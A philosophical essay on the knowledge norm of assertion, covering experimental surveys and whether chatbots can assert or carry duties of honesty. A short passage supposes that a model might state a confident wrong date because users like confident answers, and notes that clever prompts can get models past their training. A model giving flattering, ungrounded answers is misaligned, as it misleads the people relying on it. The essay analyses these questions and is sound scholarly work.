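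We can remove the contradiction fairly easily by grading things relative to one function at a time. The sweater is good for warmth and bad for looks, just as 1931 is a good continuation of the text and a bad answer. But Kelp and Simion would then have to give up the idea that an assertion is simply good or bad, and they would need a reason to prefer grading by knowledge. People who rely on chatbots for dates have such a reason, since a source that was right by luck may well mislead them next time.

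### Sixty assertions in a hundred

Ichikawa also doubts that the function supports the knowledge norm in particular. If assertion has the function of generating knowledge in hearers, its reliability is the proportion of assertions that do this. Suppose villagers make 100 assertions in a day and 60 of them generate knowledge, so the proportion is 0.60. In another 20 cases, the speakers didn't know that what they said was true, and their hearers couldn't have gained knowledge from it. If the villagers had followed the knowledge norm, they would not have made those 20 assertions, and the proportion would have been 60/80, or 0.75. So far, the norm makes assertion more reliable, as Kelp and Simion want.

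Kelp and Simion's second argument for the norm is weaker. When one villager tells another "You don't know that!", bystanders usually don't believe the speaker, so they avoid beliefs that wouldn't have been knowledge. Ichikawa replies that this doesn't raise the share of assertions that express knowledge, because the speaker has already made the assertion. It does raise the share of beliefs based on testimony that amount to knowledge. If the villagers would have believed 90 of the 100 assertions, and challenges stop them from believing 10 of the unfounded ones, that share rises from 60/90 to 60/80, while the reliability of assertion stays at 60/100. Kelp and Simion could answer that the challenge makes the speaker more careful next time. That is probably true of people, but it again depends on the speaker's dislike of criticism.

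Other rules also raise the ratio. After the villagers adopt the knowledge norm, 20 of their 80 assertions still fail to generate knowledge. Suppose that in 10 of these cases the hearers already knew what they were told, and in the other 10 they didn't believe it. A rule against telling people what they already know would raise the ratio to 60/70, or about 0.86. A further rule against saying what people won't believe would raise it to 60/60. A single rule to assert only what one's hearers will thereby come to know would achieve all of this.

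Ichikawa also considers rules that require people to speak. If the villagers who keep the knowledge norm also had to tell their neighbours anything they knew that the neighbours didn't, they might make 40 more assertions, 36 of them successful. The ratio of successful assertions to all assertions would rise from 60/80, or 0.75, to 96/120, or 0.80. The function therefore supports the knowledge norm only as one rule among many, and it supports some of the others more directly.

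One could argue that the knowledge norm is easier to follow, since speakers can usually judge what they know better than what their hearers will believe. Ichikawa points out that people can't always tell whether they are following the knowledge norm either, but a difference of degree may still matter for a rule that people have to apply during a conversation. The ratio is also odd to maximise, because a villager who makes one successful assertion a year scores a perfect 1.00. But all of these rival rules depend on speakers who adjust what they say when others object, so choosing a different rule wouldn't help with an indifferent chatbot.

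Seal (2026) raises a different problem, that some inquiries depend on keeping people ignorant. A blinded drug trial seems to be a good example. Telling a doctor which patients received the drug would give her knowledge, but it could prevent everyone from finding out whether the drug works. Seal concludes that some assertions are epistemically impermissible even though they would give hearers knowledge. Kelp and Simion's distinction helps here, because an assertion can be good of its kind even if the speaker ought not to make it. However, the knowledge norm doesn't forbid such an assertion, so the duty to keep quiet has to come from another source.

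### A norm that people enforce

Both of Kelp and Simion's norms involve knowledge. Graham, in the 2023 paper against the knowledge norm, suggests that the standard requires knowledge but the duty requires less. The paper is about our social norm of assertion, the rule that people in a community accept and enforce on one another by praise and blame. Such a rule need not be correct. It also differs from a standard for the best assertions, which exists whether or not anyone enforces it. And it may differ from a constitutive rule, since the rules that define a game aren't always enforced. For instance, referees in professional basketball rarely apply some of the rules against contact.

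If the duty is a social norm, we can find out what it requires by asking what people permit. Graham relies on surveys by Marsili and Wiegmann. In one, a watch collector called Maria tells a guest that she owns a certain Rolex, because her carefully kept inventory lists it. The inventory is wrong, but 77.5% of participants had no objection to her making the claim. Defenders of the knowledge norm reply that Maria broke a rule but has a good excuse.

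Graham's view is close to one that Turri held in 2014 and later abandoned. On this view, the best assertions are backed by knowledge, but speakers may also assert things they don't know if they have good enough grounds. This fits the case of a guide who gets 1931 from a normally excellent guidebook. The answer is bad, but few people would say that the guide wasn't allowed to give it. If this is right, the knowledge norm is a standard, not a duty. The milder duty to have good enough grounds would still need people to enforce it, so it works best on speakers who care about praise and blame.

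### No norm of its own

Greenberg argues that we don't need a special norm of assertion to explain why it is wrong to say certain things. Assertions are actions, and people ought not to act on epistemically faulty beliefs, such as beliefs they have too little evidence for.

In April 2017, for example, the British prime minister Theresa May called an early election to increase her majority, but lost that majority instead. A critic could say that she shouldn't have called it because she didn't have enough evidence that she would gain seats. This criticizes her action as well as her belief, since she could have held the same belief without calling an election. Similarly, if you sincerely tell a tourist that the station is round the corner, you are acting on your belief that it is, and if that belief is faulty, so is your action. Greenberg leaves open whether a faulty belief is one that falls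 short of knowledge, truth or justification, so the old dispute about assertion can continue as a dispute about action.

Jessica Brown objects that acting and asserting sometimes require different amounts of evidence. Sally has checked the timetable and would prefer an express train, but it doesn't matter much to her. She can reasonably board the next train believing it is an express. But she arguably shouldn't tell a stranger that it is one if he has to catch an express. Greenberg replies that boarding the train and telling the stranger are two actions, and that more depends on telling the stranger. This seems right, and it suggests that the stakes affect assertions the same way they affect other actions.

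Lies are a harder test for Greenberg's explanation, which covers only sincere assertions because a liar doesn't act on a belief in what he says. Ball thinks there is always something wrong with a lie, even one that saves a friend from a murderer, and that a knowledge norm covering every assertion can explain this. Greenberg answers that if anything is wrong with such a lie, it is the deception. "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know it" would be a strange criticism of someone who has just lied to a murderer.

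Simion objects that a norm can mention knowledge without being epistemic. A rule against dancing to songs you don't know would be an example, and she thinks the rule against acting on faulty beliefs is similar. Greenberg replies that this rule is enough to explain why we criticise assertions, so anyone who wants a special epistemic norm needs another argument for it. Simion also argues that assertion has a distinctively epistemic function, which brings back the question of how a function could give anyone a duty.

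Greenberg's argument concerns what makes it wrong to say something, so it doesn't count against a standard by which 1931 is simply a bad answer. But the norm on action is a duty that applies only to agents who act on beliefs, so the chatbot can't break it if it has no beliefs. If the people who run the museum put the chatbot on its website because they believe, on poor evidence, that it gets dates right, they are acting on a faulty belief, whether or not the chatbot asserts anything.

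## Can a human assertion be defective when the speaker is not to blame?

The guide tells the visitor 1931, which is the wrong year, because she got it from a normally excellent guidebook. Philosophers mostly agree that her answer is faulty and that she is blameless. They disagree about whether she broke a rule but has an excuse, or broke no rule at all.

In another version of the case, the guidebook's author wrongly believed that the bridge opened in 1931, but a printer's error changed the date to 1934. A guide who trusts this book has evidence that looks just as good, but she gives the right year only because one mistake cancelled out the other. Philosophers call examples like this one and the stopped café clock Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier. This guide has better grounds than one who guesses 1934, but she breaks the knowledge norm too.

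### The argument from blamelessness

Igor Douven, Jennifer Lackey and Jonathan Kvanvig think that a norm must be wrong if it condemns the guides who trusted their guidebooks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Douven's norm requires a claim to be credible for the speaker, whether or not she believes it. Like Lackey's and Kvanvig's norms, it allows both guides to answer and forbids the guess.

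Turri, in *The test of truth*, sets out the reasoning of such critics, which he rejects, in roughly these steps:

1. A speaker who has good grounds for a false assertion isn't open to blame or criticism for it.
2. A speaker who isn't open to blame has probably not broken a norm of assertion.
3. So assertion probably doesn't have a norm that requires truth.

Knowledge requires truth, so the knowledge norm would fail too. Kvanvig adds that when such a speaker learns of her mistake, she takes back what she said but needn't apologise for saying it.

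### Excuses and secondary propriety

Defenders of the knowledge norm reject the second step. Suppose Doreen is driving home after having her car serviced. Her speedometer reads 55 miles an hour, which is the speed limit, but the mechanic made a mistake and she is really doing 65. She is breaking the law, but nobody would blame her.

Williamson treats the misled speaker in much the same way. He imagines looking out on a winter's day at what seems to be snow but is foam that a film crew has put there. If he says there is snow outside, he breaks the rule, because he doesn't know it. But he reasonably thinks he knows it, so it is reasonable for him to say it, and this excuses him.

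Keith DeRose makes a similar point by distinguishing two ways an assertion can be proper. It is proper in the primary sense if the speaker knows what she asserts, and in the secondary sense if she reasonably thinks she knows it. The misled guide's answer is therefore proper only in the secondary sense. Another guide might know the date even though his doctor has wrongly told him that his memory is failing. If he stated the date flatly, his assertion would be proper only in the primary sense.

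DeRose's distinction resembles the one between a standard and a duty, but differs from it because he derives both primary and secondary propriety from a single rule. Secondary propriety means doing what seems reasonable in light of that rule. Still, if we hold speakers only to secondary propriety, the primary rule starts to look like a standard for assertions.

An assertion can also be defective when the speaker knows that what he says is true. Turri thinks that something is wrong when a person says what he knows only out of momentary confusion or a wish to embarrass somebody, and concludes that an assertion must express the speaker's knowledge. Lewis (2021), in *The knowledge norm of assertion*, replies that this confuses asserting rightly with asserting well. On Lewis's view, such a speaker follows the rule, even if the assertion is poor in other ways.

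### Are excuses being stretched?

The excuse defence can seem to protect the theory from any counterexample. Peter Pagin worries that it lets philosophers dismiss inconvenient intuitions too easily. For example, someone could propose that we may assert only what is absolutely certain, and then explain that nearly all of us constantly break this rule but have a good excuse.

Kelp and Simion try to answer this worry in "Criticism and Blame in Action and Assertion" (2017). They begin with a general account of when people who break norms are open to criticism or blame, and then apply it to assertion. If the account also works for actions like driving and cooking, the excuse wasn't invented just to rescue one theory. They also argue that the supposed counterexamples to the knowledge norm in fact support it.

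Joshua Schechter's "No Need for Excuses" (2017) raises what seems to me the harder problem, which is that in many of these cases the speaker ought to make the assertion. If a visitor asks when the bridge opened and the guide has just read the date in a reliable book, she should tell him, and he could fairly complain if she refused. An excuse can explain why we don't blame a speaker, but not why we would recommend what she did.

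A defender could answer that Doreen ought to keep her foot where it is, given what her speedometer shows, even though she is speeding. What people ought to do often depends on the information they have. This is a fair reply, but it adds a second "ought", under which speakers should follow their evidence, and that is very close to the norm the critics wanted.

### Asking people about Maria's watch

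Both sides appeal to what ordinary speakers would say, so philosophers have run experiments to find out. For a 2013 study, Turri recruited 66 people online and excluded five who failed a comprehension question. Participants read about Maria, a watch collector whose inventory lists a 1990 Rolex. Some were told that the inventory was right and others that it was wrong. Turri then asked whether Maria should tell a guest that she has the watch. More than 80% of those told it was wrong said no, compared with 3% of the others.

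In *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, Turri (2016) reports that the pattern was the same whether a curious neighbour or a federal prosecutor asked Maria about the watch. When participants could choose more freely what she should say, the most common answer in the false version was that she should say she "probably" owns one.

Turri also tested people's judgments about claims that are true only by luck. In one story, Geno buys what he thinks are metric wrenches and puts them in the garage. They are imperial, but an old metric set happens to be in a rubbish bin there. Turri asked whether Geno should say that there are metric wrenches in the garage. In some stories of this kind, most people said that the speaker knew the claim was true and should assert it. In others, most said that he didn't know and shouldn't. In both cases, a strong majority gave matching answers about knowledge and assertion,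 as the knowledge norm predicts.

Markus Kneer suspected that the design encouraged this. Turri's participants had to choose among four combined answers, and "he didn't know it but should say it" sounds as if the speaker had no good reason for the claim. In *The norm of assertion: Empirical data* (2018), Kneer therefore asked about knowledge and assertion separately. In his first experiment, with 337 participants, June looks at a station clock and concludes that it is 5:30. The clock works in one version of the story, stopped weeks ago but happens to be right in another, and has stopped and is wrong in the third.

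When the stopped clock was right by luck, only 38% of participants asked the "should" question thought June knew the time, but 95% thought she should say it was 5:30. When the clock was wrong, 65% still thought she should say this, although only 3% considered the claim true. In that case, 21% said June knew it was 5:30, so some participants were probably using "know" loosely.

Good grounds seem to matter much more than knowledge in these answers. In another of Kneer's experiments, with 149 participants, an elderly woman at an airport asks Carlos where the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. When he had read this on the departures board, 93% accepted his assertion. When he had only a hunch, 16% did, even though 85% agreed he believed what he said. This counts against the view that sincerity is enough to make an assertion acceptable.

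Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, found much the same in three languages. In the first study, Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Most participants said that Bob should say she drives an American car (80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese). The second study repeated the airport story. At least 96% in each country accepted what Carlos said when he had good evidence, compared with 12%, 7% and 2% when he had only a hunch. All 1,091 participants, counted before exclusions, were recruited through online work platforms, so the studies don't show that people everywhere share the norm.

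### "Should" and "permitted"

Part of the disagreement with Turri comes from the wording of the question. The table gives the share of participants who favoured or allowed a false assertion made on good grounds. The figures for the studies by Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel and by Marsili and Wiegmann come from Graham.

| Study | Question | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Turri, watch | Should Maria tell her guest? | under 20% |
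| Marsili and Wiegmann, watch | Should Maria tell her guest? | 11% |
| Reuter and Brössel, watch | Should Maria tell her guest? | about 19% |
| Reuter and Brössel, watch | Is Maria permitted to tell her guest? | nearly 77% |
| Marsili and Wiegmann, watch | Should Maria have told her guest? | 82% |
| Kneer, clock | Should June say it? | 65% |
| Kneer, clock | Is it permitted or appropriate for June to say it? | 85% |
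| Kneer, car | Should Bob say it? | 65% |
| Kneer, car | Is it appropriate for Bob to say it? | 90% |

Maria wants to tell her guest the truth, and readers who know that the inventory is wrong can see that saying "yes" won't achieve this. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021, *Should I say that?*) repeated Turri's experiment with 202 people to check whether participants had taken "should" to be about Maria's aims rather than a rule. Of these people, 180 said that Maria should not tell her guest she has the watch, and the researchers then asked them why.

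Half of the participants could choose as many reasons as they liked. Of these, 91% chose that Maria would fail in her intention to tell the truth, and only 10% that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to choose between two answers. Of these, 64% said that she would fail in her intention even if she broke no rule, and 35% that she would also break a rule. So most people weren't accusing Maria of breaking a rule, but a sizeable minority were.

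Marsili and Wiegmann then changed the story so that Maria had already answered. It is then too late to advise her on how to achieve her aim, so a question about what she should have said is more likely to be about rules. This time 82% agreed that she should have told her guest that she had the watch. In a separate group, 73% rejected the statement that she should *not* have done this.

The two meanings of "should" don't explain everything. Kneer used the same word in the present tense and got 65%, far more than Turri. The order of the questions may have contributed, because Turri's participants had to confirm that Maria would be saying something false just before they judged whether she should say it, whereas Kneer asked about truth afterwards. Reuter and Brössel also suspected that Turri's story influenced people by mentioning that Maria knows her inventory isn't perfect. But Turri (2021),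 in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, found in a preregistered experiment that leaving this detail out made no difference.

### Do people just want to let Maria off?

Williamson's defenders can still say that people call Maria's answer permissible because they don't want to blame her. This does happen in other cases. Across seven experiments, Turri and Blouw's *Excuse Validation* found that roughly half of people deny that a blameless rule-breaker broke a rule. In Doreen's case, almost everyone said she shouldn't be criticised, and only about half said she was doing anything incorrect. When participants could say she had broken a rule *inadvertently*, well over 90% did.

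Marsili and Wiegmann also let their participants answer that the speaker had broken a rule inadvertently. Of the 155 people who had accepted Maria's false assertion, only a few chose that answer, while 139 said that she broke no rule of conversation, given how good her reasons were. If the people who accepted her assertion had been making excuses for her, they should have switched to the inadvertent answer, as the participants who judged Doreen did.

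Some participants may have taken the awkward phrase "rules of conversation" to mean manners, so a further experiment asked about Maria's responsibility instead. Among those who found her answer permissible, 74% said that her responsibility was to answer on the evidence she had, and 26% said that it was to say the truth but that she was excusable. The excuse defence correctly describes how some people think, but most of those who called her answer permissible seem to have meant that it was permissible, not just excusable.

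Kneer asked people both whether a speaker's assertion was appropriate and whether anyone could reproach her. In the story, Julie says that there is yoghurt in the fridge. Depending on the version, she knows this, is right by luck, or has carelessly bought sour cream instead. How acceptable people found her assertion depended on whether they thought her belief was justified. Once Kneer took this into account, their views about reproaching her did not help explain the differences. So judging that a speaker may assert something doesn't appear to be the same as judging that she is blameless.

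These results fit the idea that human speakers have a duty to have good grounds for what they say, while truth is part of the standard for judging the assertion itself. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, compare assertion to a penalty kick, which succeeds only if the ball goes in, although a player who misses hasn't broken a rule. They also suggest that the duty may exist to help speakers meet that standard. Traffic laws require people to drive in ways that make accidents less likely, rather than forbidding accidents themselves, and a rule requiring good grounds could similarly make false statements less common.

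A defender of the knowledge norm might reply that most people are wrong about the rule. Still, people seem to judge speakers by the milder rule. Kneer and Marsili cite a 2023 study by Mélinda Pozzi and Diana Mazzarella in which confident speakers kept their reputations after a false but well-grounded statement and lost some credibility after a true but unfounded one.

The surveys give less support to knowledge as the standard. Nearly all participants thought that June should report the time when the stopped clock happened to be right, so they didn't seem to fault her statement for being true by luck. But they already knew that the time was correct, and her friend only needed it once, so the risk of relying on a lucky source again never came up.

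### When there is nobody to excuse

An excuse removes or reduces blame that somebody would otherwise deserve. The misled guide can have one because she could have made the date up, and we would then have blamed her. So it makes sense to ask where she got 1931, and to excuse her when she shows us the guidebook. A parrot that squawks "1931" neither has nor needs an excuse, because it could not have been at fault for any date it squawked.

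If the chatbot is a non-agent, excuses don't apply to its false answer, just as they don't apply to the parrot's. The chatbot's developer may point out that only one old newspaper notice recorded when the bridge opened. This helps to explain the mistake, as a worn spring explains why a clock runs slow, but it doesn't excuse the chatbot. Secondary propriety can't apply either, because it depends on what a speaker reasonably took herself to know, and a non-agent doesn't take itself to know anything.

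If one chatbot copies the wrong date, 1931, from a misprinted guidebook and another makes it up, their answers are equally false, but the first chatbot is more likely to get the next date right. For a human guide, this difference would also determine whether we should blame her. It could determine blame for a chatbot only if the chatbot were an agent that could be blamed for guessing.

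## Can a language model be under a duty to assert only what it knows?

A chatbot could be at fault for guessing only if it had a duty not to guess. Some philosophers think a speaker can assert something only if a norm of this kind is in force and applies to what they say. Peter Pagin, quoted in Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024), describes the idea by comparing assertion with chess, which nobody can play unless its rules are in force.

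If a norm is in force only for speakers it binds, then a chatbot that can't have duties can't assert, and so can't break Williamson's knowledge norm. Its false dates would be just as bad, but the knowledge norm, read as a duty, wouldn't explain what is wrong with them.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a speaker subject to the norm. On one view speakers must understand it, and on another they must intend to commit themselves to it. Applying either view to language models raises disputes about whether they understand or intend anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's sentences would need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. On this view the chatbot's "1931" has no literal meaning, so it isn't false. But the plaque is false, and someone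 chose its wording because of the chatbot's answer, so a standard for chatbot answers could still concern what readers will take them to mean.

### Butlin and Viebahn's account

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, tie the norm to penalties instead. They set two requirements for being able to assert.

One requirement for assertion is that the speaker's outputs have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't meet this requirement, because its outputs are at most supposed to be probable continuations of a text. A model may meet it once its developer has trained it further for "correctness" or "groundedness" (roughly, keeping to what a source supports). But a thermometer's readings also have a descriptive function, so assertion must require more than this.

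The other requirement is that the speaker be sanctionable, meaning that the people it deals with can penalise it for breaking the norm. As Williams and Bayne set it out, this involves three conditions:

- Other people keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

A museum guide meets all three conditions. Visitors notice when she gets dates wrong, she knows that they notice, and she is worse off if people stop believing her. She is worse off even if criticism doesn't bother her, so the last condition is easier to meet than Kelp and Simion's, which requires speakers to dislike criticism. The shameless gossip meets the last condition too, since he would be worse off if nobody believed him when his house was on fire.

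People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that some chatbots may be sensitive to this, because developers use people's judgements of a model's answers to change its dispositions during training. After release, the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed. But a model can still adapt to feedback that appears in its context, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). If a visitor objects to 1931, the objection becomes part of the text that the model is continuing and may change the rest of that conversation, but it usually has no effect on the next visitor's. A chatbot's sensitivity to its credibility is therefore mostly limited to training and to individual conversations.

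Butlin and Viebahn think that current models fail the condition about losing credibility, because nothing seems to be good or bad for them. They don't offer a full theory of interests, but suggest that to have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think either is true of chatbots. The journal accepted their paper in April 2024, so they were judging much weaker models than today's. But greater ability doesn't obviously change the verdict, since a system can get better at answering questions without anything becoming good or bad for it.

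### The thermometer with a feedback button

To show that the first two conditions aren't enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough people have pressed the button, the thermometer automatically cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its credibility, and it responds to their verdicts. Yet it seems implausible that the thermometer asserts anything. Pressing the button also doesn't seem to penalise it, because the recalibration that results is only maintenance.

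Retraining a chatbot after complaints looks like the same process on a larger scale. The company may lose customers over the wrong dates, just as the thermometer's manufacturer may lose them over wrong readings, but the manufacturer's loss doesn't give the thermometer a stake in its readings.

The linguist Schlangen (2025) similarly holds that, in general, something isn't a commitment if breaking it can't have consequences. But for Schlangen the consequences can be as slight as mild annoyance, and a chatbot that gets a date wrong can annoy people. Butlin and Viebahn's case against chatbots therefore depends on their view that the consequences must be bad for the one who breaks the commitment.

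### Toddlers and chatbots

Williams and Bayne doubt that the thermometer example supports Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion. The thermometer has no stake in its readings, but it also lacks many other things that asserters have. It can't defend or explain a reading, or switch from giving a temperature to asking a question or telling a story. Williams and Bayne think that if we added such abilities one by one, we would become less sure that the thermometer was doing nothing like asserting.

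They propose that chatbots are "proto-asserters", which have only some features of asserters, or have them only to a limited degree. They compare chatbots to a small child. When asked what she did today, a toddler says "zoo!" She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo, but she may only half understand her words, and she has a limited grasp of what other people think. She is on the way to asserting, like a child who manages a few unsteady steps and is neither a walker nor a non-walker.

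The comparison also raises a difficulty for Butlin and Viebahn's account. Williams and Bayne point out that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, although she can learn from a carer who tells her that the animal in the picture is a rhinoceros and not a dinosaur. Butlin and Viebahn could accept that toddlers don't assert yet. They could also point out that a toddler at least has interests, and will soon have an interest in being believed. A chatbot doesn't have interests, or the prospect of an interest in being believed, merely because its developer is working on a better one.

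Williams and Bayne think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion than chatbots are. But chatbots do better than toddlers in some respects, since they can often defend what they have stated and usually avoid contradicting themselves in the next sentence. Some evidence also suggests that models have internal states that resemble beliefs. Williams and Bayne describe a study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether statements were true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. Other researchers are more cautious about calling such states beliefs.

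If assertion comes in degrees, it isn't obvious what happens to the duty to assert only what one knows. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote, doubt that something can be a speech act "in part", and duties seem even harder to divide. For example, I may owe you five pounds instead of ten, but I can't half-owe you ten. A "partial duty" could be at least three other things.

A language model's duty to assert only what it knows could be a full duty that covers fewer cases. A chatbot might have to withhold a date when something in it registers that the date is a guess, but not otherwise. This fits the principle that someone ought to do a thing only if they can. The duty could also be a full one that carries less blame, just as a seven-year-old is blamed less than an adult for lying. But this second reading assumes that the chatbot has the duty, which is the question here.

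Or the duty could belong to someone other than the model, as it does while Sellars's small child is still learning to speak and only her parents are following a rule of action. Correcting a chatbot often looks like this. A narrower duty seems the most promising of the three ideas, but it needs evidence that a model can tell when it is guessing and act accordingly, not just that it has several features of an asserter.

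### The argument from respect

Mahrad Almotahari, in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from what people in a conversation owe each other. Cooperative speakers have "discursive respect", a disposition to give proper weight to what their partner wants from the conversation and to act on it. If a visitor wants to know when the bridge opened, a guide with discursive respect tries to get the date right for him. The argument continues roughly as follows:

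1. When people cooperate in a conversation, anyone who receives discursive respect ought to return it, since otherwise they are taking advantage of their partner.
2. So if chatbots had discursive respect for us, we would owe them the same.
3. We don't owe it to them. Walking off while a guide is in mid-sentence calls for an apology or an explanation, but closing a browser tab while a chatbot is answering doesn't.
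4. So chatbots don't have discursive respect for us.

Almotahari uses "assertion" for the way cooperative speakers pass on knowledge, and concludes that current models can't assert. People could still learn from these models, perhaps as they learn from a reliable clock.

Closing the tab does seem to wrong nobody, but this may not tell us anything about how the chatbot treats its users. A chatbot might reliably fit its answers to what a user wants to know even if nobody can wrong it. Almotahari would reply that this disposition isn't respect, because respect within a joint activity gives the one who has it a claim on the other participant. But then the argument mainly shows that chatbots have no claims on us, and we would need a further reason to think that something without claims can't have duties.

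Almotahari suggests that chatbots aren't vulnerable to disrespect in the way people are. Disrespect can make a person feel small, and current models plausibly can't suffer that harm. This is close to Butlin and Viebahn's view that nothing is bad for a chatbot, so if someone built a system with interests, probably either both arguments or neither would hold for it.

### Is the notion of assertion too human?

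Both arguments start from human conversation. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever predict that anyone who applies current theories of assertion to AI systems will find those theories "parochial". They expect that a more abstract notion of assertion would fit machines. They suggest finding it by looking for the kind of act that maximises the audience's knowledge, and they think this makes Williamson's norm tempting. They don't develop the notion, partly because Cappelen is sceptical of the whole category of assertion.

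Williams and Bayne answer that someone would have to develop the new theory and show that it is better than the existing ones, which they don't find too human-centred. The new theory also might not establish a duty. If we leave out interests, penalties and respect as peculiarities of human speakers, the chatbot's 1931 can be an assertion, and the knowledge norm can apply to it. But those features may be what makes the norm a duty for people, in which case it would apply to the chatbot only as a standard.

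One can also regulate what machines state without deciding whether they assert. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) proposes a constraint on public machine speech that is meant to apply in either case. It also notes that some outputs may be proxy assertions, which people make through the machine.

### Governed by a norm or only measured by it?

Cappelen and Dever also ask what it is to follow a norm, and whether a machine can do it. Following a norm takes more than conforming to it, since a working clock conforms to the norm that clocks should show the right time without following it. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, illustrates the difference with a courtroom recording and a witness. Both may produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene." We can only check the recording for accuracy, but the witness has obligations she can uphold or violate.

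Sarma argues that language models trained on human feedback are necessarily like the recording. On this account, a system must meet two conditions to be governed by norms. It must treat some boundaries as absolute and not trade them for something else, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one, without first calculating whether stopping is worthwhile. Sarma gives the example of a pilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. An autopilot keeps calculating, but the pilot stops because continuing on such readings is out of the question.

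Sarma argues that training on human feedback rules out both abilities. It combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else that people like about an answer into a single number, the reward. If accuracy adds 100 points to the reward, a system that maximises reward will give up accuracy whenever doing so gains 101 points of user satisfaction. It also can't stop, because it always moves to whichever output scores highest. Sarma concludes that hallucination is a permanent feature of such systems, which more training can't remove.

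### What happens when a model answers

This argument depends on Sarma's description of what a model does when it answers, and that description seems wrong. During training, a separate program called a reward model scores sample answers, and the training method adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is normally not used after training. When a visitor asks about the bridge, the chatbot needs only the probabilities of the possible continuations, say 0.22 for 1931, 0.20 for 1934 and 0.15 for the opening of "I don't know", which it can compute without comparing rewards.

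The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that rewarding a system doesn't necessarily make it aim at reward. If a trainer rewards a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens whatever in the robot led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Turner compares training to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals that try to maximise the number of their descendants.

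Sarma uses the same fact about evolution to answer a different objection, that humans are optimisers too. According to Sarma, evolution shaped human brains, but the resulting mechanisms work in their own way and don't track reproductive success from moment to moment, so people can still be governed by norms. But the same reasoning implies that a history of training doesn't by itself prevent models from being governed by norms.

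The reply has limits. Turner was writing about a particular family of training methods, though it includes one that developers have often used for language models, and had not yet analysed how pretraining affects the argument. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Some systems also generate several answers and use a reward model to choose between them, which fits Sarma's description better. And a model may have learned to please people even if it never calculates a reward, so it might say 1931 because visitors like confident answers. We would have to test a given model to find out whether it does this, because the answer doesn't follow from the mathematics of training.

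Weighted sums can implement a boundary, although Sarma could drop the claim about rewards and still insist that a network made of them can only have strong preferences, never real boundaries. Let *g* be 1 if a system has grounds for a date and 0 if it doesn't, and let *s* be the appeal of stating the date, which is never more than 10. Suppose the system states the date only when *s* − 1000(1 − *g*) is greater than zero. Without grounds, the total can't rise above −990, so the system won't state the date, however appealing that is. Real networks have no such guarantee, and Sarma rightly points out that clever prompts can get models to do what their training was meant to prevent. But people also give in to pressure. Sarma says that people who do so still have the capacity to resist, but we would need some independent way to tell that models lack it.

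The demand for absolute boundaries also seems too strict for the knowledge norm. Someone who lies to save a life breaks the norm for the sake of something more important, and we don't conclude that it never governed her speech. If a duty to assert only what one knows had to outweigh every other consideration, hardly any human speaker would have it.

Sarma's argument about filters is stronger. If a company adds a separate program that blocks unsupported dates, the chatbot's answers may meet the standard more often, but this is no reason to think the chatbot is following a norm.

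### Norms written for the model

Developers now write norms of honesty addressed to the model itself. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It is "written with Claude as its primary audience" and plays a crucial role in training. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be very helpful "while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world."

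OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". This is close to the knowledge norm but more flexible, since a chatbot that didn't know a date could satisfy it by answering "possibly 1931, but I'm not sure". Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the new version also calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant".

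OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants models to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". This bears on the distinction between rules and norms, which matters to Sarma. A programmer can use a list to enforce a rule that forbids particular outputs, but a norm such as "do not assert without good evidence" has to cover situations that nobody listed. OpenAI hopes models will follow the second kind of guidance, but this doesn't show that they can.

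Unlike thermometers, some language models have constitutions written for them, which are meant to address the norm to the model. But the text might work only as training material, and the norm would bind the model only if the model took it as a requirement on its own answers.

Harder examples in the documents would make it easier to tell whether this happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. They would also make poor tests, because if a model refuses to invent a date when honesty, safety and the user's wishes all favor refusing, we can't tell whether honesty made any difference.

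### Do models act on what they don't know?

The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) came with early results on how well its models followed an earlier version. After the 2026 revision, the company said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring training methods to instill the Spec's principles in them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

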